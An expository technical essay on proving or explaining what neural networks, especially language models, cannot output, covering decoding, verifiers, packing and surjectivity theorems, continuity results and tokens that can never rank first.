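# Formal guarantees and mechanistic explanations of what a neural network cannot output

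## What it means to say that a network cannot produce an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. A developer designs the computation, and a training procedure sets the constants. The resulting program turns an input, such as a prompt or a photograph, into an output, such as a reply or a label. Developers, regulators and customers often want assurance that certain outputs will never appear. One way to get it is to prove mathematically that the function cannot produce them. Another is to find out how the network works internally and argue from the mechanism that they cannot arise. How the two approaches relate is an open question in computer science, including whether a proof requires understanding the mechanism and what a proof assures.

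A developer who says that a model "cannot" output something may mean different things, for example that the network itself cannot produce it or that the service around the network blocks it. In January 2026 the social media platform X announced "technological measures to prevent" its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as the German broadcaster DW reported. Reuters then found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026). X's statement described the service, with its blocks and filters around the model, rather than the network itself.

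European law also uses a looser standard than impossibility. The EU's ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, the ban covers a system built for another purpose if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of it and it lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. A safeguard that very rarely failed might well meet that standard, even though a single counterexample makes "cannot" false in the mathematical sense.

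### The claim as a formula

The layout of a network's computation, with the constants left blank, is its architecture. The constants are its parameters, or weights, and θ (theta) is the usual symbol for all of them together. Filling in θ turns the architecture f into one particular network, f_θ, which gives the output f_θ(x) for the input x. Now pick a set X of inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. The claim that the network cannot produce a forbidden output is

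for every x in X, f_θ(x) is not in U.

The specification is the choice of X and U. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats it as a pair of conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs, and defines a verifier as a tool that decides whether a given network meets them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the same problem as whether any input satisfies the input condition and produces an output in the unsafe set. For classifiers, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, build U into the network by adding a layer that subtracts the score of every other class from the score of the correct one. The claim is then that none of these differences is ever negative.

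U is easy to write down for an image classifier, since it contains every label except the right one, but it is harder to define for text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) let an oracle decide which texts are harmful, and they stipulate that a harmful text stays harmful however it continues. The oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A word list defines U exactly, but if the oracle is a classifier, U is whatever that second neural network flags, and a proof about U inherits all of its mistakes.

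### What the claim ranges over

Two claims can share the formula and differ enormously in strength, depending on what "every" covers.

Results about what a network can output differ in which parameters θ they cover. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove limits for every transformer, the architecture behind most language models, regardless of training. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, instead prove that outputs *can* be reached for almost every θ. This means that the exceptions fill no volume in the space of possible parameters, much as a line drawn on a sheet of paper covers no area. Jiang and Haghtalab chose this standard because few interesting outputs are reachable for every θ, since some settings are degenerate (with all weights at zero, the network gives the same output for everything),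 and because showing that some θ reaches an output is uninformative if training never finds that θ. Their standard still doesn't settle the question for any particular network, which could be an exception.

Most constraints that developers care about concern one setting of θ. Training is supposed to have taught the model to refuse, and the same architecture with other weights would comply. A proof of a learned constraint therefore has to use the trained values, because an argument based only on the architecture would also apply to settings of θ that produce the forbidden output. The proof only has to calculate with these values, without interpreting them as, say, a weight that detects a swear word or one that triggers a refusal.

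The range of inputs a claim covers matters as much. A typical specification in the verification literature covers a small region around one example, such as all images whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by no more than some ε. A proof for that region does not cover any other inputs. For language models, one must also decide whether to include inputs that correspond to no text. The network first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and somebody with access to the model's internals could feed in embeddings that no text produces. Meyer and colleagues allow the prompt to be any such list of numbers. Typed prompts are a special case, so any output they prove unreachable is also unreachable by typing. Jiang and Haghtalab also work with embeddings, but proving that some embedding reaches an output does not show that a typed prompt can. They acknowledge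 this limitation and call it "arguably reassuring".

### Why ordinary sampling rules nothing out

What counts as the output of a language model depends on one more step, the decoding method. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

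p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator chooses the temperature, T. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer-service agent with a vocabulary of four actions. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A greedy decoder always looks up the order, but a sampling decoder denies the request about once in fifty tries at temperature 1 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2.

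In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability in every context, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive, even when the logit is negative. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. So under plain sampling, every finite string of tokens has some chance of appearing after every prompt. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) makes this point about strings that never arise from ordinary text because they split words into tokens in ways the model's own tokenizer would never use. If "output" means anything that plain sampling might return, and U contains even one finite string, then the claim that the model cannot output anything in U is false for every softmax language model, however it is trained.

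The chance may of course be absurdly small. If a token's logit is 50 below the top one, its odds against the top token at temperature 1 are exp(−50), or about 2 in 10²². A service that generated a trillion tokens a day under those conditions would expect to wait some 14 million years for it. Nobody should lose sleep over that. But the gap has to hold after every prompt. If some prompt narrows it to 10, the odds rise to about 1 in 22,000, and the same volume of text could contain the token tens of millions of times a day. Temperature moves the odds as well: at T = 2 a gap of 50 counts as 25, which gives about 1 in 72 billion. (Real computers round. A tiny enough probability becomes an exact zero in the machine, so a deployed model may have impossible outputs that nobody designed.)

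For an output to be strictly impossible, the decoder has to discard something. Greedy decoding discards everything except the most probable token, so a token with positive probability in every context may still never be chosen. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that greedy decoding may be unable to reach some outputs even if the model gives every output some probability. Truncated sampling also discards tokens, but it can keep more than one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to exactly zero and rescales. With k = 2, the toy agent looks up the order with probability 0.76, escalates with probability 0.24 and never denies the request. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which at p = 0.9 again drops the denial. Which tokens are dropped depends on the logits, and therefore on the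 prompt and θ, so whether a given token is dropped after *every* prompt is still a question about the trained weights. A mask avoids that dependence because it sets the probability of listed tokens to zero before each choice, whatever the logits are.

These senses are easy to confuse. Meyer and colleagues call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model generate it under greedy decoding, and they prove their theorems for this definition. In their introduction, they also claim that no "inference strategy" can produce the inaccessible sequences, which is too strong. They later make the defensible claim that random decoding cannot generate an inaccessible sequence with probability above 50%. This holds because if a whole sequence has a probability above one half, then so does each of its tokens given the earlier ones. Each token is then the most probable at its step, so greedy decoding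 would have produced the sequence. The argument does not apply below one half, and plain sampling can still produce the sequence because softmax gives every token a positive probability.

### Whether it is true, whether anyone has proved it, and why it holds

Once the specification and the decoder are fixed, the claim that a network cannot produce a given output is either true or false. It can be true without anyone having proved it, and someone can prove it without understanding why it holds.

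A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues call it sound if it returns "true" only for properties that hold, and complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds. Meeting just one of these conditions is easy, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "true" would be complete. Szász and colleagues also count as complete a program that searches for a forbidden output and returns "true" when it finds none, because it cannot find a counterexample where none exists. But that program is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample that does exist. Ordinary adversarial testing has the same weakness when people treat its failure to find a counterexample as a guarantee.

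Many verifiers instead overestimate what the network can output. They compute a region that contains every output the network can produce, and usually many that it cannot. If this region does not overlap U, the network cannot produce an output in U. If it does overlap, the alarm may be false, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tries to resolve such false alarms by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. Overestimation is sound but incomplete, which suits a guarantee because it never certifies a network that can produce an output in U.

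A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. On hard problems nobody knows the right answer independently, so a false "proved" could pass unnoticed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems meant to catch such errors. Every problem has a counterexample, and the designers hid some of these counterexamples from the standard search methods. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems very likely has a bug.

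*Mathematical Explanation* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Aristotle's distinction between demonstrations "of the fact" and demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Both are valid, but only the second kind gives the reason. One of the encyclopedia's examples is Königsberg, whose seven bridges nobody could cross exactly once each on a round trip. Checking all 5,040 orders in which the bridges could be crossed would prove this, but it would not help anyone predict what would happen if the city built an eighth bridge. The explanation is that a round trip leaves each piece of land as often as it arrives there, so each piece needs an even number of bridges, and in Königsberg each had an odd number.

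For a neural network, the counterpart of the bridge argument is a mechanistic explanation, an account of what the internal parts compute and how they together produce the behaviour. It often takes the form of a circuit, which Hadad and colleagues define as a subset of the network's components that researchers think drives the behaviour on some task. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that merely gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match too. They also observe that researchers can read every weight, calculate the output for any input and repeat any experiment exactly, yet still mostly do not understand the network. Knowing θ is therefore enough to start a proof, but far from enough to explain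 the behaviour.

Researchers may also have a convincing circuit but no proof. If they have tested it only on a sample of inputs, they have reason to expect the constraint to hold, but no guarantee. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often explain a large language model by studying a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate part of it, and that they then need a separate proof that the stand-in is faithful to the original. Ladner and Althoff checked the stand-ins one layer at a time because, they say, existing verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

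The kinds of evidence for a "cannot" differ chiefly in what they can quantify over.

| Kind of evidence | Parameters | Inputs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem from the architecture | All, or almost all | All, often including arbitrary embeddings | Some outputs are out of reach, or within reach |
| Mask in the decoder | Any | All | Listed tokens never appear |
| Verifier run on the weights | One θ | Every input in a stated region, usually small | No forbidden output in that region |
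| Repeated sampling | One θ | One prompt, or a stated distribution of prompts | A bound on probability, at a stated confidence |
| Experiment on internal mechanisms | One θ | The inputs tried | A reason to expect the constraint, without proof |
| Proof built from a mechanistic explanation | One θ | Every input in a stated set | A guarantee, with some account of why it holds |

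## What can be proved from the architecture alone

However it is trained, a language model cannot output every text in response to prompts of a fixed length, because there are more possible texts than prompts. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one text. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|^m prompts of m tokens, which lead to at most |V|^m different texts. But there are |V|^n possible texts of n tokens, which is a larger number whenever n > m. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts and 10⁵⁵ eleven-token texts, so at most one in 100,000 eleven-token texts can begin the model's reply to some ten-token prompt.

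This argument requires only that the network always give the same answer to the same prompt, so it applies equally to a lookup table. However, it does not identify any particular unreachable text, and it excludes nothing once the prompt may be as long as the output, because a program that repeats its prompt can produce every text. A model's context window limits the number of tokens it can take in, so most texts longer than the window are still unreachable from any prompt that fits inside it.

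### Packing prompts into a finite space

A soft prompt is a prompt made of freely chosen embeddings rather than typed tokens. In exact arithmetic there are infinitely many soft prompts, so counting them gives no limit. To get a finite count, Meyer and colleagues assume that the network has a finite precision ε, meaning that if the input space is divided into cubes with sides of length ε, the network gives the same output throughout each cube. They also assume that every embedding lies within some radius r of zero, which is reasonable because transformers normalise their activations internally.

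Their proof is a matter of packing balls into a space. An embedding has d coordinates, so a soft prompt of m vectors is a point in a space of dm dimensions. Greedy decoding sends each point to one text of n tokens, which divides the space into separate regions, one for each text that the model can produce. The formal definition of an accessible text includes a margin: the region has to have room for a ball of radius ε/2, because the network could not resolve anything finer. There can therefore be no more accessible texts than there are disjoint balls of radius ε/2 with their centres within r of zero. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius r + ε/2. Volume grows with the dm-th power of the radius, so dividing the large volume by the small one gives at most

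(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

accessible texts. Since there are |V|^n texts of n tokens, some of them must be inaccessible once n is greater than

n* = m · d · ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln |V|.

Beyond that length, each further token divides the largest possible share of accessible texts by |V|.

Suppose that d = 1,000, 1 + 2r/ε = 1,000 and |V| = 100,000. A single prompt vector then gives access to at most 1,000^1,000 = 10³⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is the number of 600-token texts. The limit is therefore 600 output tokens per prompt vector. At 601 tokens, at most one text in 100,000 is accessible from one vector, and at 610 tokens, at most one in 10⁵⁰.

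The simple count is far stronger for typed prompts. For a ten-token prompt, it excludes nearly every eleven-token output, while the packing bound excludes nothing until the output is longer than 6,000 tokens.

The designer chooses d and |V|, but r depends on the weights, so the architecture alone does not determine the number. Meyer and colleagues estimated r by running strings of random tokens through trained models, and found values from about 11 for Gemma-3 270M to 309 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The largest value in a sample may be smaller than the largest possible value, so the limits they calculate for these models are estimates rather than proven ceilings.

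### How close real models come to the limit

Meyer and colleagues tested the theorem with cramming, a task that Kuratov and colleagues devised. They froze the weights of several small open models and optimised a soft prompt of one to five vectors, trying to make the model reproduce a given text exactly under greedy decoding. They tried twenty texts at each length. The success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half of the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as the theorem predicts (R² = 0.999 for passages from books and 0.995 for random strings).

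The predicted slope fits less well. In the basic version of the calculation, it is between 7.8 and 20.4 times the measured slope, and the ratio exceeds 10 for four of the seven models, although the abstract describes the bound as "tight up to a factor less than 10". For Pythia-160M, the formula gives a limit of about 835 tokens per vector, and the ratio implies that the experiment reached about 90. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the figures are about 1,630 and 80.

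Meyer and colleagues narrowed the gap by fitting a tighter shape around the embeddings and measuring how unequally the tokens share the space. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a single token ranked first in 81% of the estimated space, while most tokens had tiny regions (a token with no region can never rank first). Together, the two refinements lower the seven ratios to between 4.6 and 10.8, with two still above 10. The calculation for unequal regions assumes that each token's share does not depend on the preceding text, so it is an approximation and not part of the theorem.

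These ratios also come from passages of books, whereas the theorem limits the accessible share of *all* possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. A model trained on prose can fill in much of a passage by itself, so a passage much longer than n* could be accessible without contradicting the theorem. Random strings are the fairer test, and the ones the models could reproduce were shorter than the book passages, which makes the gap wider.

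Failing to find a soft prompt does not show that none exists. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the target text one token at a time until the optimiser could no longer achieve perfect reproduction. From a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake. When they confined the optimiser to a small subspace of the embedding space, the average for SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 335 tokens to 957, with the model's weights unchanged. The thresholds in such experiments therefore depend partly on the search method, which may also account for some of the gap between theory and measurement.

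### Prompts of any length

Meyer and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that every transformer can produce only finitely many texts even if prompts can be arbitrarily long, but this requires a stronger assumption. They treat a prompt as a distribution that records what fraction of the prompt each embedding makes up, where a token's embedding includes its position. They compare prompts using the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average distance the embeddings of one prompt would have to move to become those of the other. They assume that the space of all prompts, of any length, divides into finitely many balls of radius ε under this distance, and that the network gives the same output throughout each ball.

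This is a strong assumption. Replacing one token in a million-token prompt changes the average by at most 2r/1,000,000. If differences that small never affect the output, no single token in a long enough prompt can affect it, yet a model that looks up a password in a long document has to respond to a handful of tokens. In an appendix, Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that finite precision does not imply the new assumption, and they give a scaling argument that makes it more plausible but does not prove it. They also offer an alternative assumption, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens does not affect the network's output, but looking up a password is a problem for that version too.

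Even if one grants the assumption, the resulting limit is too high to matter. The bound on the number of accessible texts is

(e + e(2r)^q/ε^q)^((1 + 2r/ε)^d),

where q ≥ 1 selects the version of the Wasserstein distance. With the numbers from the earlier example, the outer exponent alone is 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem excludes nothing until texts are roughly 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens long. (The corollary that states the critical length has 4r/ε in the exponent where the theorem has 2r/ε, which only raises the limit.)

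This makes it hard to accept Meyer and colleagues' claim that their experiment illustrates the result. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and collapsed beyond a length that differed between models. A model's context window is nowhere near 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens long, so accuracy more likely collapsed because the models had never been trained on strings of more than 50 tokens. Also, a model that fails to copy a string from one prompt might still produce it from another.

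### Why a normalised layer reaches every output

Jiang and Haghtalab study the opposite possibility, that every output has some input leading to it. A function with this property is surjective. Their main theorem is about the way most modern transformers build their layers. Layer normalisation, LN, first brings the input vector x to a standard size. Some function f then processes the result, for instance an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text. Finally, a residual connection adds the original x back in. The whole layer computes

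g(x) = x + f(LN(x)),

and the theorem is that g reaches every vector y, provided only that f is continuous.

In the simplest case, x is a single number that can take any value, and g(x) is x plus a term that always lies between −5 and 5. Then g(x) is below a given target when x is very negative and above it when x is very large. Because g is continuous, it must equal the target somewhere in between. For vectors, the proof takes five steps and uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself.

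1. LN subtracts the mean of the coordinates, scales the vector to length √d, multiplies it coordinate by coordinate by a trained vector γ and adds another trained vector β. However large x is, the result is never longer than √d‖γ‖ + ‖β‖.
2. A continuous function is bounded on a closed ball. So there is a number M such that f(LN(x)) is never longer than M.
3. Pick any target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). By step 2, F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M.
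4. Let R = ‖y‖ + M + 1. Then F sends the ball of radius R into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem there is a point x* in the ball with F(x*) = x*.
5. This means that x* = y − f(LN(x*)), or x* + f(LN(x*)) = y. So g reaches y.

(For constant vectors step 1 would divide by zero. Real implementations add a small number to the denominator, which also keeps LN continuous.)

The proof uses no property of f except continuity, so for this kind of layer the result holds for every θ, whether the parameters are trained, random or chosen to make certain outputs impossible. The general definition allows exceptions of measure zero, but here there are none. The same proof works for sequences of vectors. A stack of such layers is also surjective, because each layer can produce every possible input to the next.

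Other building blocks behave differently. A "no" in the table means that the failures fill some volume of the parameter space, not that every setting fails.

| Building block | Surjective for almost all weights? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron with ReLU or GeLU | No | If all the weights leading into one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate has a minimum |
| Perceptron with normalisation first and a residual connection | Yes | The theorem above |
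| Softmax attention | No | For some ranges of weights, a bounded first output forces a bounded second output |
| Attention with normalisation first and a residual connection | Yes | The theorem above, for sequences |
| Retention, a simple form of linear attention | Yes | One can solve for the inputs one position at a time |

A perceptron here is two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. If that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix has only positive weights, then no output can be lower than the constant the layer adds to it at the end.

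Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result for language models on GPT-2 by searching for input vectors that would make the final layer produce chosen sentences. They found such vectors for all forty-five sentences, including twenty from 2025 newspaper articles, published years after GPT-2 was trained. So finding vectors that make a model produce a sentence is no evidence that the sentence was in its training data.

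However, the search allowed one free input vector for every output token. A typed prompt offers only |V| fixed embeddings at each position, and the x* of the proof might not be among them. A chatbot also has to continue from its own output, and Jiang and Haghtalab show in an appendix (Theorem B.3) that their result fails in this case. Each layer adds a bounded amount to the vector at any position, so the whole network moves that vector by at most some distance C_θ. If the first output vector b₁ becomes the next input, the second output vector b₂ must lie within C_θ of b₁. So for every θ, no prompt can make the network produce a pair of vectors further apart than C_θ.

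A language model feeds back the embedding of the token it has chosen, rather than b₁, so b₂ is within C_θ of that embedding by the same bound. The weights determine whether every token can still rank first somewhere in that neighbourhood.

A network can remain surjective when its outputs are fed back in. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that, for a robot controller that takes in its own past actions and a new observation at every step, almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. Each new observation is a free input for the next action, whereas the second output vector in Theorem B.3 has no new free input. Diffusion image generators, which turn random noise into a picture, also have free inputs of the right size. If the generator uses no further randomness, then for almost all weights, almost every picture can be produced from some starting noise. This result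 does not establish how likely that noise is or how hard it would be to find.

### How both results can be true

One theorem implies that nearly all long texts are inaccessible, and the other implies that every output is reachable. The theorems do not conflict, because they apply under different conditions.

Jiang and Haghtalab work with exact real numbers, each of which can carry unlimited information in its digits. In the packing bound, this corresponds to letting ε shrink to zero, so the number of accessible texts grows without limit. Jiang and Haghtalab also let x* be as large as needed, while Meyer and colleagues keep all prompts within radius r.

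The surjectivity theorem is about a single pass that turns n input vectors, all present from the start, into n outputs, whereas the packing bound is about a model that reads its prompt and then continues from its own output. The packing bound would not exclude anything in a single pass, even at finite precision, because in the worked example it takes effect only when the output is 600 times as long as the prompt. When the network has to continue without new inputs, the theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab is also a negative result.

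### What a long prompt cannot change

The packing bound limits how many texts a model can produce. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) instead found combinations of behaviours that no single transformer can have. Their basic result is a continuity theorem for a certain class of transformers. For each such transformer and every tolerance η, there is a fraction δ such that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, their next-token probabilities differ by at most η. The fraction δ depends on the network and on η but not on the length of the prompts, so changing a few tokens before the last one in a long enough prompt can hardly affect the next-token probabilities.

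This theorem establishes a slightly weaker version of what Meyer and colleagues had to assume for prompts of any length. It guarantees only that the probabilities stay close, not that they are identical, so when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can still alter which one greedy decoding picks.

The theorem implies that no transformer in the class can learn both the endless sequence 0000… and the sequence 1010010001…, in which the gaps between the 1s keep growing. Pasten and colleagues count a sequence as learned if, from some point on, the model always ranks the correct next symbol first by at least a fixed margin. Suppose a model has learned the sequence of zeros. The share of 1s in the other sequence shrinks towards zero, so its long prefixes eventually differ from a string of zeros in less than a fraction δ of their positions. Just before each new 1, both prefixes end in 0, so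 the model must predict 0 for both. This prediction is wrong for the second sequence, and because the error recurs infinitely often, the model has not learned that sequence.

The same reasoning shows that no transformer in the class can learn every periodic sequence. If it has learned the all-zeros sequence, there is a corresponding δ such that it will fail on a sequence with a single 1 in every k positions whenever k is greater than 1/δ. It can still learn any finite set of periodic sequences, and a developer can choose which ones.

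The theorem does not give a value for δ, so Pasten and colleagues looked for its effects in small open models. They gave the models a sequence of 190 zeros and changed one zero at random in each of a hundred trials. The predicted next symbol never changed. In a more practical test, they introduced a syntax error into each of a hundred short Python functions by changing one token. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer about whether the code was valid in 21% of cases, and Phi-4 in none. These results fit the theorem, but a small model may fail to detect a syntax error for many other reasons.

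The theorem also does not cover all current models. It requires positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position, to stay within fixed bounds. The common rotary encoding meets this condition, but some schemes that scale attention with prompt length do not. More importantly, the theorem covers only a fixed number of reasoning steps before the answer, so it does not apply to the many current models that write out more reasoning for longer prompts.

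### Why no such theorem can prove a learned constraint

A learned constraint cannot be proved from the architecture alone, because the proof would have to hold for every θ, and some weights break the constraint. For example, someone could train the same architecture to write one threatening sentence and nothing else. Pasten and colleagues point out that for any one sequence, some transformer in their class learns it, since the positional encoding can store the sequence.

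A theorem that holds for every parameter setting θ can limit the number of texts a model can produce, or the patterns it can learn together, but it can't single out the harmful texts. Exchanging the entries for "yes" and "no" in a trained model, both in the embedding table and in the matrix that computes the logits, gives another setting of the same architecture. This second model behaves exactly like the original with the two words exchanged, and the theorem has to be true of both. Repeated swaps can turn any ten-token text without repeated tokens into any other, so a theorem that excluded one such text, whatever the prompt, would have to exclude them all.

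Proofs from the architecture alone can show that a constraint fails. If the inputs include arbitrary embeddings and the output is the final vector of a single pass, no training can make any vector unreachable for a transformer with the usual normalised layers. Jiang and Haghtalab take this as further evidence that safety training is not a sufficient defence on its own. The argument is sound when someone can feed vectors into the network, but it does not settle the question for typed prompts.

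A theorem about almost all weights could still be useful for trained networks if training, which starts from random weights, is unlikely to end at an exception. The strongest example of this reasoning is a result about inputs rather than outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all weights, any two different prompts leave a transformer in different internal states at the last token. The distance between the two states depends so smoothly on θ that it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one θ that separates the prompts rules out the first case. They also prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot move randomly distributed starting weights into a set with no volume with positive probability, so the result holds with probability one after any finite number of training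 steps. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

But the proof is about ideal training with exact numbers. It does not cover training that clips weights or gradients or uses low-precision updates, as von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. When von Strauss rounded the internal values of trained models to 4 bits, some different prompts ended up in the same state, although none did at 8 bits. Training may also favour the exceptions. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) found that the noise in gradient descent can pull a network towards weights at which some neurons vanish or become copies of one another, even though the set of such weights has zero volume. Responding to a similar worry, Jiang and Haghtalab argue that trained matrices only come close to these degenerate cases and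 never reach them. That is reasonable in exact arithmetic, but a weight that keeps shrinking on a real computer can eventually round to exactly zero.

Computers store every weight as a fraction, and the fractions have zero total length on the number line. A statement could therefore be true for almost all weights and still be false for every network that anyone has ever run. That would be a strange coincidence for most natural properties, but a theorem about almost all weights does not rule it out.

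Even this weaker kind of theorem is unavailable for a learned constraint. Suppose that some weights θ′ make the model produce the forbidden text under greedy decoding, with no ties. Each token of the text then has a higher logit than every alternative by some margin. Since the logits change continuously with the weights, all weights close enough to θ′ also produce the forbidden text, and they fill a region of nonzero volume. The constraint holds in one non-negligible part of the parameter space and fails in another, and we can tell which part a given model is in only from its trained weights.

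## Guarantees from the output layer and the decoder

A proof of a learned constraint has to use trained weights, but sometimes it needs only a small share of them. In a language model, all the earlier layers together produce a vector h of d numbers, and the last layer turns h into logits. It does so with an output matrix W, which holds one vector w_i of d numbers for each token. The logit of token i is the dot product

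z_i = w_i · h,

and some models also add a trained constant b_i, called a bias. Depending on where its output vector lies, a token may be unable to get the highest logit for any h at all. W and the biases are enough to prove this, however large the rest of the network is.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the basic result for models without biases. It uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. If a token's output vector w_t lies inside the convex hull of the others, then it is a weighted average of them:

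w_t = Σ a_i w_i, where no a_i is negative and they add up to 1.

Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives z_t = Σ a_i z_i. This weighted average cannot exceed the largest z_i, so some other token always has a logit at least as high as z_t.

For example, let d = 2 and put four tokens at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fifth at the centre, (0, 0). For h = (h₁, h₂), the highest corner logit is |h₁| + |h₂|, while the centre's logit is always 0. The fifth token therefore never has the single highest logit, though all five tokens tie when h is zero. If training moves the fifth token to (2, 0), outside the square, its logit becomes 2h₁. At h = (1, 0), the fifth token then has the highest logit, because its logit is 2 and no corner's is more than 1.

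This kind of guarantee applies to greedy decoding. Apart from ties, the token at the centre always ranks third, because two corners have positive logits and two have negative ones. Top-k sampling therefore never produces it when k = 2, but always includes it among the candidates when k = 3. Under plain sampling, its probability can be as high as one in five. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, could also produce it.

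Biases change which tokens can win. If the centre token has a bias of 1 and the corners have none, it wins whenever |h₁| + |h₂| is less than 1. The model can then output the token only if the earlier layers produce an h that small. Even without biases, a token outside the hull of the others wins for some h, but the earlier layers may never produce such an h. Examining W can therefore prove that the model cannot output a token, but is not enough to prove that it can.

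### Testing a trained matrix

Nobody can draw a convex hull in 4,096 dimensions, but a computer can search for a winning h directly. Token t wins if

(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i.

These are linear inequalities in h, so deciding whether they have a solution is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently. For the centre of the square, two of the four inequalities are h₁ + h₂ < 0 and −h₁ − h₂ < 0, which contradict each other. Whenever there is no solution, a list of weights a_i like those above gives a short proof (with biases, the weighted average of the b_i must also be at least b_t). At most d + 1 of the weights need to be nonzero, and anyone can check them with simple arithmetic.

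Demeter and colleagues had no exact test that was fast enough, so they used an approximate one on small models with d between 50 and 200. It classified between about 2,000 and 6,200 words as interior. However, they had tuned it to flag at least 1,000 words in each model, so these counts are poor evidence of how common the problem was.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, introduced the exact test and the word "unargmaxable" for tokens that can never rank first. Since the linear programme was slow for large vocabularies, they began with a quick search. It starts at h = w_t. If another token ranks first there, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie and checks again, up to 2,500 times. Finding an h where token t ranks first proves that t is not unargmaxable, so only the remaining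 tokens need the linear programme.

None of the seven language models tested, which included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Of the 143 translation models, 13 did, all of them among the 32 from the Helsinki NLP group. The 4 models from Facebook's research lab, the 82 from Edinburgh and the 25 from the Bergamot project had none. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary", and a model could still spell these words with other tokens.

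These results have two small limitations. Grivas and colleagues assumed that every coordinate of h lies between −100 and 100, and checked this assumption for two models. In his doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (2024), Grivas adds that the solver can miss a winning region too small to hold a ball of radius 10⁻⁸.

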